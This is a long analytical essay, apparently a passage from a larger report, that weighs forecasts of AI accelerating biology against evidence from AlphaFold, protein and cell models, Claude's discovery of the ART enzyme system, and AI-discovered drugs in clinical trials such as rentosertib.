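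There is good evidence that the gap is large, but still little evidence that it is widening. If METR's ratings of open-ended work keep rising as they did over the past year, the gap may turn out to be mostly a delay.

### What tests of biology measure

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecasts progress in biology by extending the trends on existing benchmarks. This method works only where scores have already started to rise, so Epoch treats the result as a minimum.

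Epoch expected that within a few years AI would solve the public benchmarks for docking, the prediction of how a small molecule such as a drug sits in a protein. It expected models to be able to answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols by 2030. For example, a model might be given a procedure containing an error and the disappointing result, and have to say which step to change. Epoch thought predicting how any two proteins interact would take longer, and it was less sure of the date.

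All three abilities would help a drug developer, but they cover a small part of the work. In a docking test, a model typically receives a protein and a molecule known to bind to it, and predicts the molecule's position. A high score does not show that the model can distinguish strong binding from weak, or a safe molecule from a toxic one. Correcting a protocol does not show that a model can identify which experiments are worth running, and none of these tests covers the choice of drug target.

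A benchmark score also does not convert into a rate of discovery. A model that improves from 80% to 95% on protocol questions makes a quarter as many mistakes. That could prevent many of a laboratory's failed experiments, or very few if most of them fail because the hypothesis was wrong. Epoch expects desk-based research to flourish by 2030 and the physical parts of science to advance proportionally less.

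### When powerful AI might arrive

The period in Amodei's original forecast begins when powerful AI arrives. The simplest way to estimate that date is to extend METR's curve. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. Models would reach it in the autumn of 2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months. But a model that completes half of all year-long programming tasks would not yet meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes Nobel-level biology.

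AI could also arrive sooner than the curve implies if it speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for signs of this in the company's internal data. As Mowshowitz summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback behind an intelligence explosion, and he writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. Outsiders can do little to check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

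Anthropic's faster progress could also be a one-time speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and progress was roughly linear before and after. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, there is no reason to expect another speedup.

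Forecasters outside the companies give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts, assuming it happens this century, and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

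| Basis | Milestone | Date | 5 to 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027 to 2028, or considerably later | 2032 to 2038, or later |
| METR's curve, 3.6-month doubling | Year-long software tasks, half the time | 2028 | 2033 to 2038 |
| METR's curve, 7-month doubling | Year-long software tasks, half the time | 2030 | 2035 to 2040 |
| Superforecasters | Better than top professionals in all desk-based jobs | 2047 | 2052 to 2057 |
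| Experts | Better than top professionals in all desk-based jobs | 2050 | 2055 to 2060 |

The panel's milestone is easier than Amodei's in one respect, since a 90th-percentile biologist is far below a Nobel Prize winner. But it requires AI to excel in *every* desk-based occupation, and a model could transform biology while remaining a mediocre judge or diplomat. The panel's dates are therefore probably much later than the arrival of AI that can do excellent biology. The panel also answered before most of the year's mathematical results, which may have changed some members' minds.

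For the compressed century to be complete by November 2036, powerful AI has to arrive by late 2031, even if the compression takes only five years. If it takes ten, powerful AI has to exist already. An arrival by 2031 is consistent with METR's curve, provided that AI's progress on open-ended scientific work trails its progress on software by no more than a year or two.

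## Why forecasters expect AI capability to carry over quickly to medicine

If powerful AI arrives by late 2031, Amodei's forecast for 2036 depends on how much it speeds up biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he estimates a tenfold speedup, which he reaches by asking what biologists need besides intelligence. Building hardware and running experiments take time, so he doesn't expect even superhuman AI to solve every problem within days. But he expects it to help substantially, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress. Hassabis argues from a biological problem that AI has already solved.

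### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with the other inputs held fixed, its marginal return. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as an input of this kind and asking what runs short when there is a great deal of it. He lists five things:

- **Speed.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
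- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being smarter would not help much.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that even enormous computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **People.** Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what anyone may do, including in clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence gets around these.

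He thinks that speed, data and complexity matter most in biology, and that human constraints become important once trials begin. He expects most of these limits to loosen as AI finds ways around them.

A standard formula from economics shows what is at stake. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence working on biology and *E* everything else, such as laboratories and data, with both equal to 1 today. Then

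pace of progress = *I*ᵃ × *E*¹⁻ᵃ

where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much intelligence matters. If *E* stays at 1, the results are:

| Value of *a* | Pace with 100 times the intelligence | Intelligence needed for a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.3 | 4× | about 2,200× |
| 0.1 | 1.6× | 10 billion× |

Millions of fast AI scientists could make up for a fairly low *a*, but not for a very low one. The formula also assumes that more intelligence can always make up for fewer experiments. If each discovery instead requires a fixed number of experiments, the pace of discovery stops rising once there are more good ideas than laboratories can test. The disagreement between Amodei and his critics is mostly about which description is closer to the truth.

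### The argument in five premises

Amodei's reasoning about biology comes down to five premises:

1. AI will be able to do nearly everything a biologist does, including directing the people or robots who carry out experiments.
2. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
3. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, so many more brilliant researchers would make them at least ten times as often.
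4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can work on many at once.
5. Most other progress in biology and medicine, including new treatments, follows from these discoveries.

If all five are true, 50 to 100 years of progress could fit into 5 to 10.

Exponential growth in AI is evidence only for the first premise, and mainly for when it will come true. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about four hours as a sign of how far AI had come since 2024. The following month he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the exponential had gone as he expected, give or take a year or two.

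The other premises are about biology. Amodei's argument doesn't depend on AI improving after it meets his definition of powerful AI, but it would fail if biologists lacked the data to use AI, even if AI kept improving exponentially. Further growth might still help. With *a* at 0.3, multiplying intelligence by ten every year would double the pace of biology every year. Amodei doesn't count on this. He expects powerful AI to help build even more powerful AI, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine because other inputs will run short. He may be too cautious, since an AI far beyond any human scientist might find shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

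The date is also less certain than Amodei's November video implies. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that he put a 90% chance on powerful AI arriving within ten years, or by early 2036. If it arrived then, the compressed century would end between 2041 and 2046, so his 90% doesn't apply to the 2036 deadline.

### Can AI do the whole job?

Amodei argues that his "virtual biologist" would collect better data. He is replying to the many biologists who think that AI can only analyze data and that good analysis can't make up for bad data.

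Laboratory work often fails for reasons nobody thought to record. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there. Rodriques expects people to stay closely involved until robots can do this.

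Amodei's premise allows for that, because his virtual biologist can have people do the physical work. A technician can show the dish to a camera and let the AI work out what is wrong. But then the number of technicians and laboratories limits the pace of research, however many AI scientists there are.

Hassabis expects less independence from AI in the near term. In an interview published early in 2026 (Hassabis and Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*), he said that for the next decade or so hypotheses would come from human experts, whom AI might make ten or a hundred times as efficient. He thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that AI can't yet do it. AI has since solved many famous mathematical problems, but people had posed them, so his point about choosing questions still stands. If he is right, ending all disease within a decade would depend on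 human scientists for the crucial ideas.

### Is talent what biology lacks?

Amodei has in mind discoveries such as gene editing with CRISPR, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a treatment that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He gives three reasons to think talent is the limit. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. They also often come from small, neglected projects, so money alone can't explain them.

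CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. He writes that scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The history supports him less than this suggests, because most of the delay came before anyone understood what CRISPR did. Researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but didn't know what they were for. An experiment first showed in 2007 that they help bacteria fight viruses, and scientists were editing human cells with CRISPR about six years later.

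Part of that delay still supports Amodei's argument. The first strong clue, published in 2005, was that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Researchers found the matches by searching databases. An AI searching constantly might have found them as soon as the sequences were available, but someone had to sequence the viruses first.

His other evidence is also ambiguous. Successful scientists attract money, equipment and good students, so they might make repeated discoveries even if they were no cleverer than their rivals. People remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the thousands that failed. Amodei also mentions the long neglect of mRNA vaccine research, but in that case the idea already existed and its inventor lacked support. Many new ideas from AI would make it harder to win support for any one of them, unless AI also helped funders choose. The evidence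 shows that intelligence matters a good deal in biology, but the tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says.

### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could bring 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very skeptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent because running more projects at once doesn't make each one finish sooner.

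Suppose every major project needs ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes six months and depends on the results of the last. Each project then takes five years. With enough laboratories, AI scientists could run a thousand such projects in parallel and finish them all in five years, but after one year each project would have completed only two rounds.

To finish sooner, researchers need fewer rounds or shorter ones. Amodei expects AI to reduce the number of rounds by designing better experiments and learning more from each. McCarty thinks slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Inserting a new piece of DNA into cells, a routine step, takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Faster-growing organisms could shorten some of these waits. The standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, doubles every 20 minutes, while a species from a salt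 marsh doubles in 9.4. In the example above, halving both the number of rounds and their length would cut five years to 15 months. For a disease that takes decades to develop, such as Alzheimer's, the wait is much harder to shorten.

Running many projects at once also costs money. Unless AI reduces the number of experiments behind each discovery, making ten times as many discoveries will take ten times as many experiments, plus the staff, animals and materials to run them. Costs don't always keep falling. McCarty reports that the price of synthesizing DNA dropped from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has been flat or rising since 2020. Amodei doesn't estimate how many laboratories his compressed century would need.

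### From new tools to new treatments

Amodei says major discoveries drive more than half of progress. Suppose they drive exactly half, and AI makes them ten times as frequent without speeding up anything else. Biology as a whole would then move 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 9 to 18 years. If the two halves have to happen one after the other, as when researchers spend years turning a new tool into a treatment, the total time would fall only to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, a 1.8-fold speedup. So the tenfold figure requires the rest of medicine to speed up almost as much as the discoveries do.

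Genome sequencing, one of Amodei's own examples, is a reason to doubt this. By McCarty's figures, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. It halved every 14 months on average, faster than computing improved under Moore's law, but the output of new medicines did not grow nearly as fast. McCarty attributes this to scientists having become much better at reading DNA than at understanding it. Markov Bio, in an essay on biomedical progress, also observes that basic biology has sped up without a matching acceleration in medicine.

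Amodei could answer that sequencing only reads DNA, whereas CRISPR and CAR-T change living cells, and that several such tools together might achieve what none could alone. He says CAR-T has already largely cured some types of leukemia. Treatments still need trials, but he expects these to take about a year for a drug that works very well, as they did for COVID vaccines. Any reason to doubt that trials can be so short is also a reason to doubt the tenfold speedup, even if AI makes discoveries as fast as Amodei hopes.

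### The argument from protein structure

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, so a computer could never check them all. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 shapes that biologists had measured over several decades, and could predict a new one within seconds. Within a year, Hassabis's team had used it to predict the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science.

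Hassabis thinks the method will work much more widely. He argues that most things in nature have a stable structure that has survived over time, so a neural network should be able to learn the patterns and search only the plausible possibilities. The next version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how pairs of molecules interact. He hopes to move on to chains of interactions, then to a simple cell such as yeast, and eventually to a whole organism. With an accurate virtual cell, biologists could explore ideas on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory, and use laboratory experiments only to confirm the results.

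He also says what makes a problem suitable for today's AI. It must involve a vast number of possibilities, there must be enough data or a simulator to learn from, and there must be a clear goal. Protein structure meets all three conditions, but preventing Alzheimer's disease does not:

| Condition | Predicting protein structure | Preventing Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Vast number of possibilities | About 10³⁰⁰ shapes per protein | Countless drugs, doses and times to start treatment |
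| Enough data or a simulator | About 150,000 measured shapes | Mostly brain tissue from people who have died, and poor animal models |
| A clear goal | The shape found in nature | Years of good memory, with no proven short-term substitute |

Dattani and Trefethen write that approved Alzheimer's drugs can clear some of the amyloid plaques that build up in patients' brains but don't cure the disease, so an AI trained to find the best plaque-clearing drug might be pursuing the wrong goal.

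Even for proteins, there is little data on anything but structure. Hassabis says that 150,000 shapes were "just about enough". DeBenedictis and her co-authors looked for data that would let AI predict a protein's function from its sequence, and found about a dozen datasets with more than 5,000 measurements each. They judged that all of these combined were nowhere near enough for even a rudimentary model. Goals are often vague as well. *Why is AI for Biology so difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a biologist who wants to understand how proteins interact in a cell. Before a computer scientist can start, the biologist has to specify the proteins, the type of cell, the conditions, and what counts as an interaction.

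Claus Wilke, a computational biologist, doubts that the solved problems are typical. Dattani reads from Wilke's post "We still can't predict much of anything in biology", in which he recalls papers from the 2000s that gave the impression that protein design was solved. Researchers had supposedly mastered the design of new folds by 2003 and the design of enzymes by 2008. Both are still active areas of research, and Wilke warns that none of the available methods may work well on the particular protein a biologist cares about. Dattani says researchers have so far mostly chosen problems with plenty of data and a good chance of success. One problem that remains, according to McCarty, is predicting whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene, which biologists can't tell without trying. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes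 have unknown functions.

Methods that look disappointing as general theories of biology can still save a laboratory months of work, because a drug developer doesn't need to predict everything. A common task is to design a protein that binds to a chosen target. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan, who has used such methods, says this problem was perhaps "kind of solved" with a program called BindCraft, though he adds that others reasonably disagree.

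AlphaFold's success is good evidence that AI can solve a hard biological problem once the data exist, but much weaker evidence that it will soon solve problems for which nobody has collected the data. With newer instruments and AI that chooses what to measure, researchers may collect the next dataset much faster than they collected protein structures, which took decades. But data on what happens to people over 20 years take 20 years to collect, unless researchers find an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome.

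### How much must anyone understand?

Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, makes a broader objection. He has also been on Anthropic's board since April 2026, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026), so it's hard to dismiss him as a rival with no stake in AI. In a November interview with the *Financial Times*, summarized in 赵's *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (2026), he estimates that we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, and says that AI does better with code and language because we understand those much better. He disagrees with the AI companies about how long it will take to fill that gap in understanding.

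He expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8 within the next decade. He also hopes that 12% of the drugs entering human trials will succeed, up from 8%. That would give patients 50% more new medicines from the same number of candidates. This would be a large gain, but far less than a century of progress in ten years.

The 5% can't be a measurement, since nobody knows how much there is to understand. The comparison with language is also doubtful, because AI learned to write fluently from trillions of words, without a complete theory of grammar. Narasimhan's objection is stronger if it is about missing data rather than missing understanding. In The Biologist's *The new era of predictive biology*, Jacob Kimmel says systems biologists hoped to measure every connection between the molecules in a cell and then redesign the system, but their methods worked only for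 the simplest interactions. The alternative is to train AI to predict what a treatment will do without first mapping every connection. This would get around the lack of understanding, but it requires records of a great many treatments and their effects.

Drugs discovered without an understanding of the disease are another problem for Narasimhan's argument. Dattani's oldest example is Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine in 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was. He had learned that dairymaids who caught cowpox didn't get smallpox. The discoveries of artemisinin for malaria and xanomeline for schizophrenia also owed more to screening and luck than to theory. If 5% was enough for discoveries like these, AI may not need to fill most of the gap.

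But the same cases count against Amodei's view, because intelligence alone would not have produced any of these medicines. Jenner had to collect cases from many farms, and the other two medicines were found only through testing. AI might well have helped researchers decide what to test. Trefethen sees no reason why a language model couldn't have picked promising recipes out of the old Chinese texts that led to artemisinin.

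In other cases, understanding came before the drug. To design the HIV drugs called protease inhibitors, chemists needed to know the shape of an enzyme that the virus depends on, and AlphaFold now predicts shapes of this kind. AI can therefore help whether or not understanding comes first, but both approaches still depend on people making observations.

Trefethen, taking the side of an AI enthusiast, imagines an AI that designs a safe ultrasound device for studying the brain and needs just 17 measurements on 12 monkeys. Dattani replies that someone still has to get the monkeys and take the measurements, and that for many diseases there is too little data to suggest a good hypothesis. She describes a cluster of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in a small town in the Alps. Researchers interviewed the patients and their families in detail and found that all 13 patients had eaten certain poisonous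 wild mushrooms, while nobody in the comparison group had. The link still needs confirmation. An AI could have suggested asking about mushrooms, but it could not have found the link in medical records if nobody had asked.

### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test whether AI can do a biologist's whole job by giving similar laboratories the same budget and problem, with an AI directing half of them. After two years, independent laboratories would try to repeat both groups' findings. Repeating the test with each new generation of AI, while keeping the number of experiments fixed, would also give a rough estimate of the returns to intelligence. If better models kept producing more confirmed discoveries per experiment, Amodei's case would be much stronger. If the gains leveled off, laboratories would need more experiments as well as better AI.

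The claim that talent is scarce is easier to test. Hassabis suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. For a biological version, researchers could train an AI on papers and DNA databases from before 2005 and ask it for the most promising new tools. If it ranked CRISPR gene editing near the top of a short list, that would support Amodei's claim that clever people could have found the technique sooner. The researchers would have to keep all later knowledge out of the training data and count the bad suggestions as well as the good ones.

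Modelers could test the idea of a virtual cell by publishing predictions for thousands of experiments before anyone runs them, including experiments on cell types absent from the model's training data. Success would answer much of Wilke's objection within a few years. Laboratories could also measure how many rounds of experiments a typical project needs with and without AI.

The claim that one discovery a year drives more than half of progress is harder to test, because it depends on how historians divide credit between a tool and the work that follows. The claim that treatments follow quickly from new tools takes longest to test, because researchers must first develop the treatments and give them to patients. For slowly progressing diseases such as Alzheimer's, a clear answer might not come before 2036.

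## What AI has achieved in biology and drug discovery so far

There is already some evidence on how well AI's abilities carry over to medicine. AlphaFold, the basis of Hassabis's optimism, has given biologists predicted protein shapes since July 2021, long enough for economists to measure how biologists used them. Companies have also run human trials of dozens of drugs that AI helped discover.

### What AlphaFold changed

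AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts only a single snapshot of a protein's shape. Proteins change shape as they work and when they bind to a drug, and Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, list both kinds of change among the things laboratories must still determine by experiment. A drug must also dissolve, reach its target and not poison the patient, and the target's shape reveals little about whether it will. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) relays a warning from John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, that AlphaFold has not "solved" biology or made drug design straightforward.

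Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that the number of protein structures laboratories measure has hardly changed since AI became able to predict them in seconds, even though measuring one can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. One reason is that a prediction makes the experiment easier. X-rays record only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, and researchers usually fill in the rest by starting from the known shape of a similar protein. Now they can start from a prediction, and the use of predictions for this purpose rose sharply for proteins that had no similar protein with a measured structure.

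To see whether other research benefited, Hill and Stein looked at 570,000 well-documented proteins. About 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added little to what biologists knew about those proteins but a lot to what they knew about the rest. After the release, basic research on the proteins without a measured structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. This comparison can't show how much research grew in total, because some biologists may have switched from one set of proteins to the other. Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, gives the example of a laboratory that had identified a key protein in zebrafish reproduction but lacked the expertise to determine its structure. The researchers learned enough from the prediction to plan their next experiments.

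Hill and Stein found that published tests of whether small molecules bind to proteins whose structures AlphaFold newly predicted did not increase in the three years after its release. Their data are noisy, and companies often keep such tests secret. Three years may also be too short, since biologists usually have to learn what a protein does before anyone tries to develop a drug that targets it. Still, AlphaFold, the best example so far of AI solving a central problem in biology, has had no measurable effect on even the first stage of drug development.

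Mohnen and Gans found that AlphaFold also changed which structures laboratories measure. They compared proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a fully covered protein, the number of measured structures rose 41%, and the number of additional structures for already-measured proteins rose 64%. The number of proteins measured for the first time did not increase. These results are compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat if laboratories moved their effort toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. Many of the additional structures show a protein in a new position or attached to another molecule, which is useful to drug designers. But laboratories found fewer unfamiliar folds, so the next generation of AI will have richer data on familiar proteins and less on unexplored ones.

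### The enzyme system Claude found

Predicted shapes have also helped in the search for new CRISPR enzymes. Biologists usually search databases for sequences similar to a known enzyme's, but two enzymes can keep similar shapes long after their sequences have diverged. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, and her colleagues found previously unknown Cas13 enzymes by combining AlphaFold's structures with older software. The researchers knew what they were looking for, whereas Anthropic's search, announced in September 2026, let the AI decide more of what to look for.

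The company gave its Claude Mythos 5 model one instruction, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The model searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) describes how copies of the model worked for 21.5 hours without human input, with one agent carrying out each task and another reviewing it. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for scientists to read.

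The most interesting find came from outside the main line of investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, in a virus that infects bacteria, when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and looked for similar systems and earlier descriptions. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why this matters in the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody anticipated. Human experts can notice them but cannot read billions of sequences.

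The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, which stores the guide sequences that direct CRISPR enzymes to their targets. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that the discovery of CRISPR began with a similar oddity. The company's scientists then found in the laboratory that infected cells copy the array into distinct short RNAs. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them.

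Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it works on these RNAs or that it can edit DNA. To turn ART into a medicine, researchers would have to find out what it does, make it edit DNA at a chosen place, get it to work accurately in human cells and deliver it to the right tissue, all before the first trial. Scientists reported editing human cells with CRISPR at the start of 2013, and regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine, for inherited blood disorders, nearly 11 years later. If ART could edit human cells in 2027 and then progressed at the same pace, the first ART medicine would arrive in about 2038. It might go faster, because CRISPR's developers have already solved many of the problems of delivery and safety testing, but ART may also turn out to be useless for editing. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes an enzyme that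 Doudna's team designed with AI, which is already closer to a working tool because it binds and cuts DNA.

Researchers dispute how much of the discovery belongs to Claude. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate in Copenhagen, says his unpublished dissertation work describes essentially the same finding. He kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and thinks it more plausible that the search relied more on prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and says such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

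Even if Mestre saw the pattern first, agents that can independently find it in a day would greatly help biologists by speeding up the search for candidates. The experiments to find out what each candidate does would take as long as before.

### Biological models and the limits of data

Claude is a general language model. Other AI models train directly on proteins, genomes or measurements of cells. If these models improved with scale as reliably as language models do, growth in compute would advance biology more directly.

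The evidence is mixed even for proteins, which have the most data. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in natural sequences. In 2023, a team at Meta reported that its ESM-2 models got better at predicting structure as they grew from 8 million weights to 15 billion. In *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?* (2025), Pascal Notin examined how well models predict the effects of mutations on protein function, using results on ProteinGym, a large collection of laboratory measurements. Accuracy stopped improving at no more than a few billion weights, and the largest models often did worse than medium-sized ones. A likely reason is that larger models get better at predicting which sequences exist in nature, which depends on accidents of evolution as well as on how well a protein functions.

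Making models larger still seems to help with protein design. In 2025, the company Profluent reported that larger versions of its ProGen3 model could generate working proteins from a wider range of families.

Models of whole cells are less advanced. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven models, five of them large models trained on data from many cells. In one test, the models had to predict how a cell's overall gene activity changes when researchers switch on two genes at once. None did better than the simplest method, which added together the changes that each gene causes alone. That method assumes that the two genes don't influence each other's effects, so the models had learned nothing useful about such interactions, which a virtual cell would have to predict. Newer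 models may do better, but in 2025 more training had not yet produced this ability.

A shortage of suitable data could explain much of this. Protein sequence databases double every four years, according to Yoon and colleagues, which is growth of 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19-fold a year. Suppose the Chinchilla rule applied to proteins, so that the network and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it could usefully grow by

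1.19² ≈ 1.41-fold a year

compared with fivefold for language models. Developers have some slack, because they have not yet trained on every known sequence and can go over the same data more than once. Other kinds of data are much more expensive. Laboratories have determined about 130,000 unique protein structures since the 1970s, and at $100,000 each, doubling that number would cost $13 billion.

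General language models offer a way around some of these limits because they can improve through training on other subjects and apply those skills to biology. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, depending on the setup, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At a 12% success rate, a laboratory would need to make and test about eight designs to expect one that binds, while at 28% it would need fewer than four. Anthropic says this step has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. However, most molecules that bind to a target never become drugs.

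### AI-discovered drugs in trials

"AI-discovered" has no agreed definition. It can mean that AI picked the target, designed the molecule or matched an existing drug to a new disease, with people doing the rest of the work in every case. Which drug came first can depend on the definition. For example, Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in Phase 3 trials in late 2025, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Its target was already well known, and the companies that discovered it relied on software that calculates the physics of how molecules bind, combined with machine learning.

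The best-known count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They looked at companies built around AI, used a broad definition that includes repurposed drugs and vaccines, and found 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. Few had completed a phase by the end of 2023:

| Phase | Completed | Successful | Success rate | 95% range |
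|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The ranges are standard calculations of what chance alone could produce with so few trials. The Phase 1 success rate, 80% to 90% in the paper, was well above the industry's historical average, while the Phase 2 rate was close to it. A drug can pass Phase 1 without having any effect on the disease, as long as people tolerate it. A high Phase 1 rate suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that are safer and more predictable in the body, although companies may also have chosen well-understood targets that were unlikely to cause unexpected problems. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. These early results gave no sign that AI had become better at the harder task of choosing what to treat and how, though with only ten trials a large improvement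 could have gone unnoticed.

BenevolentAI's eczema cream BEN-2293 targets a family of proteins involved in both itching and inflammation. The company used AI to choose these targets. In a Phase 2a trial that reported in 2023, patients tolerated the cream well, but it reduced neither itching nor inflammation more than a placebo did. The company soon announced that it would cut about half its staff.

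Recursion, another AI drug company, used AI to compare images of healthy and diseased cells and identified an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a condition in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. In a Phase 2 trial with 62 patients, brain scans after a year of treatment suggested that the clusters might be shrinking at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

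### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the strongest candidate for a medicine that AI found from start to finish. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico's program PandaOmics picked the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and Chemistry42, another of its programs, designed a molecule to block it, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The medical news outlet AJMC reports that finding the drug candidate took 18 months and that the first tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began.

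The 12-week Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received the drug. Researchers gave a placebo to 17 patients and assigned 18 to each of three dosing schedules: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which shrinks as the disease advances.

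In the group taking 60 mg once a day, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL, while in the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL. A rise is remarkable in a disease that normally gets worse. But with such small groups, the trial's published 95% ranges are wide: 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. The difference between the averages is 118.7 mL, and combining the two ranges gives an uncertainty of about 130 mL in either direction:

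√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130

The true difference could therefore be between slightly below zero and about 250 mL. The headline figure also comes from the best-performing of three groups, which tends to exaggerate a drug's effect. Several patients had liver injury that needed monitoring, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*.

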